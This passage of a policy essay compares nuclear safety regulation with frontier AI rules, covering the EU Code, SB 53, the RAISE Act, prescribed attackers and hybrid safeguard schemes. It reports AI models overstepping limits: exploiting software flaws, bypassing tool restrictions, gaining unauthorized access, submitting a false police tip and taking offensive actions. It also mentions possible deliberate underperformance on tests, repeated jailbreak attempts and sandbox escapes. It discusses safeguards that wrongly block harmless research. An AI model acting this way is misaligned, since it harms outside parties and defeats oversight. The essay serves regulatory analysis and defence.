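| Choice of risks | Four risks that everyone must assess | Further risks, and the scenarios for each | Structuralist |
| Risk estimation | An estimate of probability and severity | The method and its precision | Rationalist |
| Acceptance | Criteria and a safety margin | Where the limits lie and how wide the margin is | Rationalist |
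| Safety measures | Robustness against attack | Which measures to use | Rationalist |
| Security | Minimum attackers and 25 objectives | Equivalent ways to meet the objectives | Structuralist |
| Incident reports | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | How much detail is appropriate | Structuralist |

### Who judges compliance in the EU

Under the Code, the developer is the first to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. By the time it releases the model, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risk is acceptable and describes the safety margins and the conditions that would invalidate the justification. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval, and the office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days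 late if it sends an interim version.

Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. They need access to a version with few safeguards, and the Code suggests 20 business days is enough for most tests. If a company searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators, it may proceed without them, but must account for the added uncertainty. The Code thus treats outside testing as a way to reduce uncertainty, and other evidence or a wider safety margin could replace it.

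The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

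The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The companies had volunteered some documents, which the office judged insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

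In November, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By December 6, the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Nobody yet knows how it will decide whether a safety margin is too small.

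### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Their frameworks must explain how they assess dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of internal use. The law fixes which topics a framework must cover but not which measures a developer must take. For instance, a company must describe its security, but the law doesn't require encryption or background checks.

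SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These figures determine which risks a developer's framework must address. They don't limit how likely such an incident may be, so they aren't an acceptance criterion.

Some duties are the same for every covered company. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger to life. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

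This gives companies a reason to promise little. OpenAI's 35-second limit for halting a model would be easy to enforce if it were part of the company's framework, because a court could check it against a log. A promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk would be much harder to enforce. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York came closer to setting a limit on risk. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which was a vague acceptance criterion. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets up an oversight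 office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

Federal policy could still weaken both laws. President Trump has signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but the states have continued to legislate, according to *AI*, a commentary by a former Goldman Sachs employee (Parekh, 2026).

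### Amodei's proposal for federal law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants stronger rules than these. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the proposal Amodei published in November. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block a release or stop internal training. It would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

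The power to stop training is the biggest departure from current US law, and it matters because the Hugging Face incident happened before any release. Parekh compares the combined proposals to a license to train.

Amodei would also require companies to give resident evaluators roughly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors place examiners inside banks. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors, to slow the process by which AI improves AI. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait. An agency would also control the pace of progress by blocking models that reached a capability threshold without matching safety and security. Amodei had considered limiting computing power, but now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer.

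Outside testing, resident evaluators and the waiting period are structuralist requirements, since they would apply even if a company estimated that its risk was low. The power to block a model is rationalist because it depends on whether the risk is "unacceptable", a term no more precise than the wording New York dropped.

An earlier draft was more specific about the harm. Anthropic proposed in October that the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. These thresholds match SB 53's, and they also don't specify how probable the harm must be, which a regulator would need to know. The government could block almost every capable model if "threaten" covers any conceivable chance of harm, but hardly any if it means that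 harm is more likely than not.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal has been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised comprehensive AI legislation, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects the administration to veto it.

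### What an inspector can check

The choice between fixed layers and risk arguments determines what kind of regulator a country needs. If the layers are fixed, an inspector with ordinary security training can ask for the registry of devices that hold a model's weights, compare it with the devices in the building, and check that the company reported an incident within five days. If something is missing, the company can do little to dispute it.

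Judging a risk argument requires much more. To test Anthropic's claim that serious hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", a reviewer would need to understand how the company trained its models, examine the raw results of its experiments, and know which experiments it left out. Few people can do this, and most of them work for developers. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the chapter, the people who led the chapter's drafting recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They also urged the Commission to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruits from the leading developers by approaching candidates directly and paying well above normal government rates.

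A developer can still pass a checklist with a safeguard that doesn't work. The Code's security measures include sandboxes, which isolate a model from other computers. An inspector who checked only that a sandbox existed might have passed OpenAI the week before the Hugging Face incident.

Inspectors can better check a developer's claims about a layer by testing it. Suppose a developer reports that its classifiers miss one dangerous request in 100, and an inspector sends 300 disguised requests of the same kind. About three should get through, so twelve would be good evidence that the reported figure is wrong. The AI Office's power to evaluate models seems well suited to such tests, but the office has less to enforce afterwards under a law that doesn't require classifiers or set a passing score.

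### Outdated rules and companies that judge themselves

Fixed requirements, such as the EU's computing threshold, can quickly become outdated. The Code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They recommended reviewing the chapter on those duties about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. Regulators also can't just adopt an established standard, because most AI risk management standards were written for narrower systems, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

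A requirement to use the "state of the art" stays current as the field changes because it doesn't name a method, but that also makes it hard for an inspector to tell when a company has violated it. The Code's security appendix is a better compromise, because it sets fixed objectives but lets companies replace outdated measures without waiting for the law to change.

The opposing worry is that flexible rules let developers judge themselves. In November, an open letter from several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained that the EU's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. In September, Amodei conceded a similar point about Anthropic's lengthy risk reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing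 what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) treats this as proof that a long report may still be incomplete.

Resident evaluators would make omissions easier to find, since they could look for evidence the company hadn't offered. But after years inside the company they might come to share its assumptions, and access alone wouldn't let them stop a release. Amodei's proposal would give an agency that power, but the agency would still need a standard for deciding when the evaluators' doubts outweighed the company's argument.

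## Where the comparison with reactors fails

An agency with the power to block a model would probably borrow methods from nuclear regulators, but some of those methods depend on facts about reactors that don't hold for AI. Most of these differences weaken the rationalist case, though a few do more to weaken the case for fixed layers.

### Attackers who adapt

A layer's probability of missing an attack changes once attackers learn how the layer works, but the rationalist's formula treats it as fixed. An attacker who meets a better classifier rephrases the request, or gives up on the product and tries to steal the weights. In a reactor, a cooling pipe breaks because of corrosion or a bad weld, and installing better pumps doesn't make it break somewhere else.

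Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose four independent layers each miss one request in ten, so one request in 10,000 gets past them all. Someone who sends 7,000 different versions has an even chance that at least one succeeds. The successful version may work nearly every time, for anyone the attacker shares it with, raising the stack's miss probability for that version from 0.0001 to almost 1.

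Rationalists can deal with part of this by measuring how often a determined campaign succeeds, instead of a single request, using testers who have an attacker's time and money and adapt after each failure. They would still have to guess the number of attempts per year, because it depends on what people decide to do. Structuralists are in a better position, because an attacker who hunts for the weakest point is a good reason to require several kinds of protection, so that finding one weakness isn't enough to get through. But attackers can also read a published list of required layers, and a developer can comply by using safeguards that attackers have already learned to beat.

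### Models that work around restrictions

AI models sometimes do something close to searching for gaps in their safeguards, whereas radioactive material can leak through a crack but doesn't look for one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that used a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, bypassed the limits of a tool for fetching web pages, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In the last case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about an unsolved killing while inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact.

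A rationalist would want to know how often this happens. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). But the testers had asked the model to extract protected data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on, so the figure should not be used as a failure rate for the public product.

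This difference weakens both views. How often a restriction fails depends on the skill of the model it restrains, so a rationalist can't assume that last year's failure rate still applies. A structuralist who requires isolation has to worry about whether staff set it up correctly, as well as whether the barrier is strong enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, in the evaluations it reviewed, models never broke through the boundary of its sandbox tooling but did make use of various configuration errors.

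The best defense of both views is that a model can cut corners without being an adversary. In its study of earlier and more severe cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that the models kept working on the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to hide what they had done. A layer outside the model can stop it from cutting corners without relying on its judgment. Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Relying on the model's judgment would be unwise, because when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions.

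Anthropic also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior. According to Rijo, the tools blocked every case in the October report, but staff already knew about those cases. Keeping a fixed barrier until there is good evidence for removing it seems sensible when nobody can yet estimate the failure rate.

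### Physics and operating records

Engineers know how much heat a reactor core gives off after shutdown and how much pressure escaping steam puts on the containment, and they have decades of records on pumps and valves. AI developers have nothing comparable, which weakens the rationalist view more than the structuralist one.

But regulators licensed dozens of American reactors before the first large-scale probabilistic risk assessment appeared in 1975. The NRC history quotes the agency's advisers as saying that reactor rules had "evolved without the benefit of these probability distributions". Regulators had therefore taken the structuralist approach and tested designs against prescribed accidents. So a lack of risk estimates is a poor reason to delay requirements on AI.

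The precedent helps structuralists less than it seems to. Early regulators lacked data on accident frequencies, but they could use physics to argue that a plant able to survive the break of its largest pipe would also survive smaller breaks. Three Mile Island showed that even this kind of reasoning could mislead them. Nobody can make a similar argument about jailbreaks, because a model that resists an elaborate attack by experts may still fail against a simple rewording. Structuralists can keep their list of functions, but prescribing a severe test is much less useful when passing it doesn't show that a model would pass milder ones.

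### General-purpose models and quick replacement

A reactor has one purpose, and its design stays largely the same for decades. Risk management standards start with what a system is for, as Ziosi and colleagues note, but the users of a general-purpose model decide that, and other companies adapt it to new industries. Developers also replace models much sooner than reactors are replaced. If a risk estimate takes three months to prepare and the developer replaces the model after six, the estimate is available for only half of the model's life. This is a bigger problem for rationalists than for structuralists, whose list of functions can stay the same across several models even if the devices that perform them have to change.

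Rationalists can reply that safeguards often outlast models too. The same account checks, response staff and classifiers may protect several generations of models, so records of how well they work can build up. These records apply only partly to a new model, because it may give more dangerous answers when a layer fails.

Developers can also add or repair software after release, whereas a utility can't easily build a containment around a running reactor. Suppose a jailbreak leads to ten dangerous answers a day. Fixing it in one day instead of 60 cuts the total from 600 answers to ten, the same reduction as adding a layer that misses one attempt in 60. A rationalist might accept fewer layers at release from a developer that could prove it repairs flaws this quickly.

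However, staff can only repair flaws they have noticed, so a developer that relies on repair has more reason to keep its monitoring. Software safeguards are also as easy to remove as to add, whereas staff cannot switch off a reactor's concrete containment building for a test. OpenAI's staff, for example, had reduced the safeguards on the models that attacked Hugging Face.

Reactor protections have also changed after being put in place, only more slowly. The NRC's *Protecting Our Nation* describes how the agency revised its approach to emergencies after Three Mile Island and its security rules after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The ease of changing software is therefore a difference of degree, and it doesn't weaken either view much.

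### Copied weights

Nuclear fuel is hard to steal. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), a rule on defending nuclear sites against attackers, calls most spent fuel "self-protecting" because it is large, hot and highly radioactive. When one power plant tested fuel that contained plutonium, the agency waived some of its rules against theft, partly because each fuel assembly was over 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds. A model's weights, by contrast, are a file that a thief can copy without removing the original.

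Even a small chance of theft can greatly change the rationalist's calculation. Suppose there would be 0.1 attacks a year without safeguards, and four independent layers (refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and DNA screening) each miss one attempt in ten. Attacks through the product then occur 0.00001 times a year. If the same attackers had a stolen copy of the model, only DNA screening could stop them, and the frequency would be 0.01. A 1% chance of such a theft therefore adds 0.0001 attacks a year, ten times as many as the protected product. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers are certain to have access to a copy, and the frequency is the full 0.01.

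The rationalist view can account for this fairly well, because its calculation includes theft as a separate route to harm and shows that the next dollar should go to security. This is harder to do on the structuralist view, because most of the layers on its list can disappear together. Structuralists can fairly reply that the 1% is a guess, and that a developer shouldn't need to settle it before securing the weights. For published weights, structuralists can require little of the developer except keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, and other researchers partly reversed that protection in Evo 2.

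### Safeguards that block legitimate work

A reactor's containment building is expensive but doesn't interfere with anyone's use of the electricity, whereas many AI safeguards interfere with use of the product. Suppose users send a million biology requests, 100 of them dangerous, and a classifier wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It blocks about 20,000 harmless requests to stop at most 100 dangerous ones. Four independent layers with the same error rate would block about 78,000 harmless requests.

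This is a bigger problem for structuralists, who insist on a layer whatever its drawbacks. Some of the blocked users may be developing vaccines, which are one of the last layers of defense against a biological attack, so an additional safeguard could conceivably make people less safe. A rationalist can include that loss in the calculation, although an acceptance criterion that only limits harm would leave it out.

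Structuralists could limit the problem by borrowing a distinction from nuclear law. By law, the NRC cannot consider economic cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, but it can compare costs when choosing how to provide that protection. An AI regulator could similarly make detecting and interrupting misuse a fixed requirement, then prefer the measures that burden users least, such as vetted access for scientists. This is a good answer if some measure works without blocking much legitimate research. If none does, somebody has to decide how much research to sacrifice, and structuralists have no method for making that decision.

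### Marginal and total risk

Making one reactor safer lowers the total risk from reactors, but making one AI model safer may not lower the total risk from AI, because attackers can switch to another model. Suppose three developers offer equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one of them. If one developer withdraws its model, the attacker uses another and the risk stays the same. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist without it, is zero, even though withdrawing all three models would eliminate the risk.

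According to Ziosi and colleagues, safety-critical industries mostly compare the risk remaining after safeguards with a fixed criterion. They mention one comparative rule, from European transport, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That rule is reasonable for railways, where the existing system is a stable standard. In AI, each developer's latest release can become the baseline for its competitors, so total risk can gradually rise across the industry, as it can when one company compares each model only with its last.

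Rationalists who set a criterion for each developer have a related problem, because ten developers that each meet a limit of 0.0001 attacks a year could together produce 0.001. A regulator can fix this by setting a limit for the industry and dividing it among developers, but a single company can't. Fixed layers at one careful company may not help much either if attackers can use another company's model, which is partly why Anthropic ties some of its plans to what competitors do.

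A developer's restraint can still prevent harm in two cases. While no other model offers a particular dangerous capability, attackers have nowhere else to go, so competitors don't weaken the effect of the developer's safeguards. Some harms also wouldn't shift to another developer. If OpenAI had isolated its test models properly, the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have happened through a competitor's model instead. Competition is therefore a strong argument for rules that bind every developer, but it doesn't favor either fixed layers or risk estimates as the basis for those rules.

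### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators have long dealt with intelligent attackers, but through their security rules rather than their safety rules. NRC's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines a design basis threat as a description of the type, composition and capabilities of an adversary that a security system must protect against. According to the NRC, the idea has been part of American regulations since 1979. NRC's *Threat Assessment* describes two such threats, one for sabotage that could release radiation and one for the theft of material usable in weapons.

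The 2007 rule defines attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and who know the site well enough to find the equipment that matters. They may have help from an employee. They can attack as one group or as several through different entrances, and can combine the assault with a bomb in a truck or boat. The rule also covers cyberattacks. A plant must be able to defeat these attackers with "high assurance", and its owner can't avoid this requirement by arguing that an attack there is unlikely.

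The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes three zones at each plant, with tighter restrictions on access toward the center. The NRC rule on the design basis threat leaves such measures to other regulations and each site's security plan. The NRC then stages mock attacks, in which the attackers first study the plant's defenses and can use what they learn to decide whether to concentrate their force or split up. These exercises account for an attacker's ability to adapt much better than a pipe-break analysis could.

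To decide how strong an attacker to plan for, NRC staff analyzed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of past attacks and looked at tactics that potential adversaries had used, discussed or trained for. The agency stops at the largest adversary that private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat. It says it doesn't plan for the worst case because there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine. Having a stopping point is an advantage over structuralists who keep asking "What if this fails?", because they have none.

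The limit also excludes attacks from the air, because private guards can't fire missiles at aircraft. In about 820 public comments, people asked the agency to consider steel shields around plants or similar barriers, and it refused. A 1967 rule had already excused plant owners from defending against foreign enemies, after fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. Critics suspected that cost had determined the new limit as well, which the agency denied.

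But the NRC did require plants to prepare for the damage such attacks could do. In 2002 it ordered them to plan ways of cooling the core, the containment and the spent fuel after a fire or explosion had destroyed large areas of the site. The order applied whatever the cause, so it added a structuralist layer behind the defences designed for the prescribed attacker.

### A prescribed attacker for AI

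Nuclear security is a closer model for misuse and theft than reactor safety is. The EU Code already sets something like a design basis threat for stolen weights, because it specifies the minimum set of attackers that safeguards must withstand. A fuller version could also cover misuse of the product and the model's own behavior. The numbers in this table are invented, except for the theft figures, which come from the Code.

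| Threat | Prescribed attacker | How to test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the product | Three people, one with a biology degree, who have three months, $50,000, 30 accounts and any public AI model | Mock attackers read everything published about the safeguards, seek a harmless stand-in for dangerous instructions, and retry after each failure | Staff stop every team before it has the complete instructions |
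| Theft of the weights | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, helped by one employee | Hired intruders try to copy a dummy file | The file never leaves the company |
| Workarounds by the model | The developer's most capable model, with its refusals weakened and its usual tools | The model gets tasks it can finish only by breaking a restriction | Layers outside the model block every attempt before it takes effect |

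This would settle several of the arguments about layers. The regulator could require a developer to withstand one attacker without knowing how many exist. Like any test of the whole stack, this one could also reveal weaknesses that the layers share. The developer that wants to drop its monitoring could repeat the first test without it. A team that spreads its questions over 30 accounts would probably succeed, in which case the monitoring would have to stay. If no team succeeded, the regulator could let the developer drop the monitoring, unless a separate rule required it.

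However, passing the test is only limited evidence of safety. If 20 teams try and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about seven of every 50 such teams attacking in a year would succeed on average. To estimate yearly risk from the test result, the regulator needs the number of real attackers, which nobody knows. Choosing a budget of $50,000 rather than $5 million also requires judging which attackers are likely, and an AI regulator would have far fewer past attacks to study than the NRC did.

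AI attackers also have advantages that a group storming a power plant lacks. They can fail in private and with little loss, try again soon, and share whatever works. Their tools improve with every new model. After September 11, the NRC took about nineteen months to impose its strengthened design basis threat by order, and didn't write it into a general rule until 2007. An AI regulator that took as long would be testing developers against attackers using models several generations out of date. The NRC can now revise details such as weapons faster because it keeps them in restricted documents outside the rule. An AI regulator could do the same, but outsiders would then struggle to judge whether the prescribed attacker was strong enough, and critics of the 2007 rule made a similar complaint.

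Police and the armed forces are responsible for defending nuclear plants against attackers beyond the prescribed level, and governments would need to take on that role for AI companies that face hostile states. The 2002 order suggests that a developer's rehearsed warnings to health authorities and DNA companies should work even before staff know whether the cause was a jailbreak, a theft or an employee.

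A regulator could extend the scheme to address some of the other differences. It could add a second pass mark that limits the share of harmless requests the safeguards refuse. It could also test every developer of comparable models against the same prescribed attacker, as the NRC does for comparable plants, and give weak models exemptions like those the NRC gives small research reactors. But no version of the test works for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because the developer can no longer guard them. The regulator would have to decide separately whether to allow the release.

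## Combining fixed layers with estimated risk

If a developer's safeguards defeat a prescribed attacker with monitoring switched off, the regulator must still decide whether a separate rule should require the monitoring. Under the hybrid view, the regulator requires a few kinds of protection from every developer and uses risk analysis to set how strong each one must be. The 1999 paper recommended this option but only sketched it, and NRC staff worked it out in more detail a few months later.

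### King and Holahan's design for reactors

Tom King and Gary Holahan presented the staff's design at the January 2000 meeting of the agency's advisory committees. King wanted "some floor on defense-in-depth regardless of what your PRA says", according to the NRC transcript. Every plant would have four fundamental elements: limits on the events that start accidents, means of preventing a core melt, the ability to contain radioactive material if the core melts, and emergency planning. Drouin and colleagues list redundancy, diversity, safety margins, quality assurance and testing among the implementation elements. A plant would need more or less of each depending on the uncertainty and the risk goals.

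Holahan said the fundamental elements didn't have to be equally strong, but a plant couldn't skip any. When Apostolakis asked whether a plant with an excellent containment could have core-damage accidents ten times as often as the goal allowed, Holahan said no. King likewise wouldn't let a plant do without redundancy just because a calculation showed that a single system was highly reliable.

Risk estimates determined how reliable the variable measures had to be. Plants lose outside power fairly often, so the systems that respond must almost always work. Large pipe breaks are much rarer, so the plant can meet its goal with a less reliable response to them. The containment has to be equally good in both cases. But a fixed layer doesn't work against some accidents. When a steam generator tube ruptures, radioactive material can bypass the containment, so King would assume the containment stops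 nothing and require more reliable systems to prevent core damage.

### How other industries combine the two

The five industries that Touzet and colleagues compared all combine fixed and probabilistic requirements, but in different ways.

| Industry | Fixed part | Probabilistic part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand prescribed accidents | A PRA covers thousands of accident sequences |
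| Aviation | The aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff | Safety staff rate hazards by likelihood and severity |
| Finance | Regulators test banks against a prescribed severe recession or market fall | Banks estimate the loss they will exceed on only a small share of days |
| Cybersecurity | Analysts score how severe a software flaw is, largely ignoring how likely an attack is | Insurers and companies simulate yearly losses in money |
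| Submarines | The US Navy certifies a boat only on verifiable evidence | Engineers estimate the risks of new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

The cybersecurity example is weak, because a severity score ranks flaws without requiring anyone to fix them. The Navy's SUBSAFE program is the strictest. Its inspectors don't accept probability estimates for certification because nobody can verify them. But the program covers only whether the hull stays watertight and whether the boat can recover from flooding. Such a strict rule is probably practical only because it covers so little.

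Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs a similar combination. For the most severe harms, they want a probability of zero, backed by a deterministic proof of safety. Their own examples don't support a standard that strong. The takeoff test shows that an aircraft can survive losing an engine, but it doesn't reduce the probability of a crash to zero.

Touzet and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can provide such proofs for today's models. The open-ended behavior that makes a PRA difficult also prevents developers from listing every severe scenario, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into interpretability and into AI whose safety can be proved.

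Until that research succeeds, a regulator can't require proof that a model will never give a dangerous answer, but it can require certain functions around the model and test how well they work. This provides a much weaker guarantee than proof would.

### A hybrid for biological misuse

For the model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator might require four functions that the developer controls. The minimums in this table are invented.

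| Fixed function | Minimum, whatever the risk estimate | What the risk estimate determines |
|---|---|---|
| Keep control of the weights | A prescribed team of thieves fails to copy them | How much stronger a team to plan for |
| Make dangerous answers rare | Filters and refusals stop at least four in five expert attempts | The number and strictness of filters, and who gets looser access |
| Detect and interrupt misuse | Staff stop at least four in five of the campaigns that get past the filters | The share of conversations scanned, and the number of reviewers |
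| Warn others who can limit the harm | Staff can promptly alert health authorities and DNA companies | How often staff rehearse |

The developer then has to meet two conditions. Each function must reach its minimum, and the stack as a whole must meet the acceptance criterion:

upper estimate of attacks per year without safeguards × share that gets past the filters × share of those that staff miss ≤ target

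Suppose the upper estimate is 0.1 attacks a year and the target is 0.001. A developer that only just meets both minimums gets 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004, four times the target. It could reach the target by cutting the filters' miss rate to one in 20, or by cutting both miss rates to one in ten. Filters that miss only one attempt in 100 would also meet the target with no detection at all, but the hybrid rules this out because detection would be below its minimum.

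Combining the two views resolves the dispute over monitoring more precisely than either view alone. The developer must keep detecting misuse, but it may replace its monitoring with a cheaper method that also does this, or scan fewer conversations if it can still meet both conditions.

Different attacks need different measures, as different accidents do in King's design. If a developer faces 1,000 crude attempts and ten expert campaigns a year, and wants no more than one success of each kind, it must stop 99.9% of the crude attempts but only 90% of the expert campaigns. Automatic filters suit the crude attempts, while human investigators can spend time on the experts. This division won't last if an expert publishes a working jailbreak. For theft, the developer should assume that its filters and monitoring stop nothing, as King did with the bypassed containment.

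### Evidence for relaxing a measure

A nuclear plant owner who wants to change the plant's safeguards must show more than a low risk estimate. The NRC tests that Drouin and colleagues describe require a reasonable balance between preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. The owner must also keep the plant's barriers independent, check for new common-cause failures, and avoid relying too much on procedures to make up for weaker equipment. Holahan told the January meeting that these tests allow changes in the amount of defense in depth, but that an owner who wanted to remove the containment "ought not to bother" applying.

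An AI developer that wanted to scan one conversation in ten instead of all of them could face similar tests. Testers with a working jailbreak might run 50 campaigns under the reduced scanning. If staff missed no more than five, the regulator could be 95% confident that staff would miss fewer than one in five such campaigns, the minimum in the table. The regulator would then recalculate the total risk and check that the change hadn't created a new shared weakness, for example by moving the monitor onto the same base model as the filters.

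The developer should also show that its risk model includes the kinds of failures that actually occur. Holahan recalled that analysts hadn't modeled about half of the significant accident precursors (events that could have led toward core damage) in a recent NRC report. Apostolakis objected that some might be variations on accidents that the models did contain. He added that safety systems had proved about as reliable as PRAs predicted. That reliability is compatible with Holahan's observation, because analysts may know how often a pump fails without knowing every way an accident can start.

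An AI developer could keep a similar tally. If four of its last eight serious misuse cases took routes missing from its risk model, a low risk estimate would be a poor reason to relax any measure. Finding no such cases among the eight would be encouraging but not conclusive, because staff can count only the misuse they find. Any permission to relax a measure should also lapse when the developer releases a more capable AI model, since the same miss rate could then lead to more harm.

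### When to delay release instead of adding a layer

Adding safeguards doesn't always reduce uncertainty enough. In 2002 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, proposed a procedure for this problem, which Drouin and colleagues summarize:

1. Complete an initial design and assess its risk.
2. Identify the main uncertainties and decide whether they are acceptable.
3. If they aren't, compensate with risk management, closer monitoring of performance, more safety margin, or more redundancy or diversity.
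4. Assess the uncertainties again. If they are still unacceptable, go back to the design and the risk assessment.

The last step keeps engineers from endlessly adding layers to a design that needs changing. For an AI developer, going back to the design means delaying the release. A workable rule would be to delay whenever no safeguard the developer has built and tested would make the model meet both conditions of the hybrid.

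One reason to delay is that a fixed function doesn't work. If staff miss half of the campaigns that get past the filters, adding another filter won't bring detection up to the required minimum. A developer that plans to publish a dangerous model's weights has the same problem permanently, because it can't interrupt misuse on other people's computers. Under this rule it could offer the model only through its own service.

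Another layer may also be useless if a single jailbreak already lets too many attempts past the whole stack. If the developer can't fix that shared weakness or add a layer that the jailbreak doesn't affect, it should wait.

The estimate may also be too uncertain for the available layers to make up for. If experts raised the upper estimate from 0.1 attacks a year to 1, a developer that had only just met the target would need another layer that stops nine in ten of the attempts that get past all the others, and it might have one. If they raised the estimate to 10, the new layer would have to stop 99 in 100, which few developers could show. Research to narrow the estimate would then be more useful than another safeguard.

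Touzet and colleagues suggest that risk estimates may stop being useful as AI advances, because models may get nearly perfect scores on the available tests or deliberately underperform on them. They expect this to happen at about the capability level where the possible harm becomes severe enough to require deterministic guarantees. Developers couldn't then calculate how much protection to add, and the rule would require them to wait.

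Regulators could allow partial release as well as full release or none. According to the NRC's minutes, Apostolakis suggested pairing the goal of one core-damage accident in ten thousand years with a limit of one in a thousand years. Similarly, if a developer's risk estimate fell between an AI regulator's goal and limit, the developer could release its model only to vetted scientists while strengthening the safeguards. If the estimate exceeded the limit, nobody outside the company would get access.

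A delay should have a stated purpose, such as completing a laboratory trial or repairing a safeguard, so that everyone knows what would end it. The delay protects only against misuse of the public product. Thieves can still steal an unreleased model, and the attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, so the developer has to keep security and monitoring running during the delay.

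### Is the line arbitrary?

Critics can object that nobody has a principled way to decide which protections belong in the fixed part. Holahan conceded that some of his categories were "a little bit arbitrary", since engineers can describe the same system as preventing core damage or as mitigating the event that came before it. Brian McIntyre of Westinghouse told the meeting that when the company designed its AP-600 reactor, it had trouble learning what balance the NRC's staff wanted, or when the design had enough mitigation. In one case the staff made Westinghouse add a containment spray.

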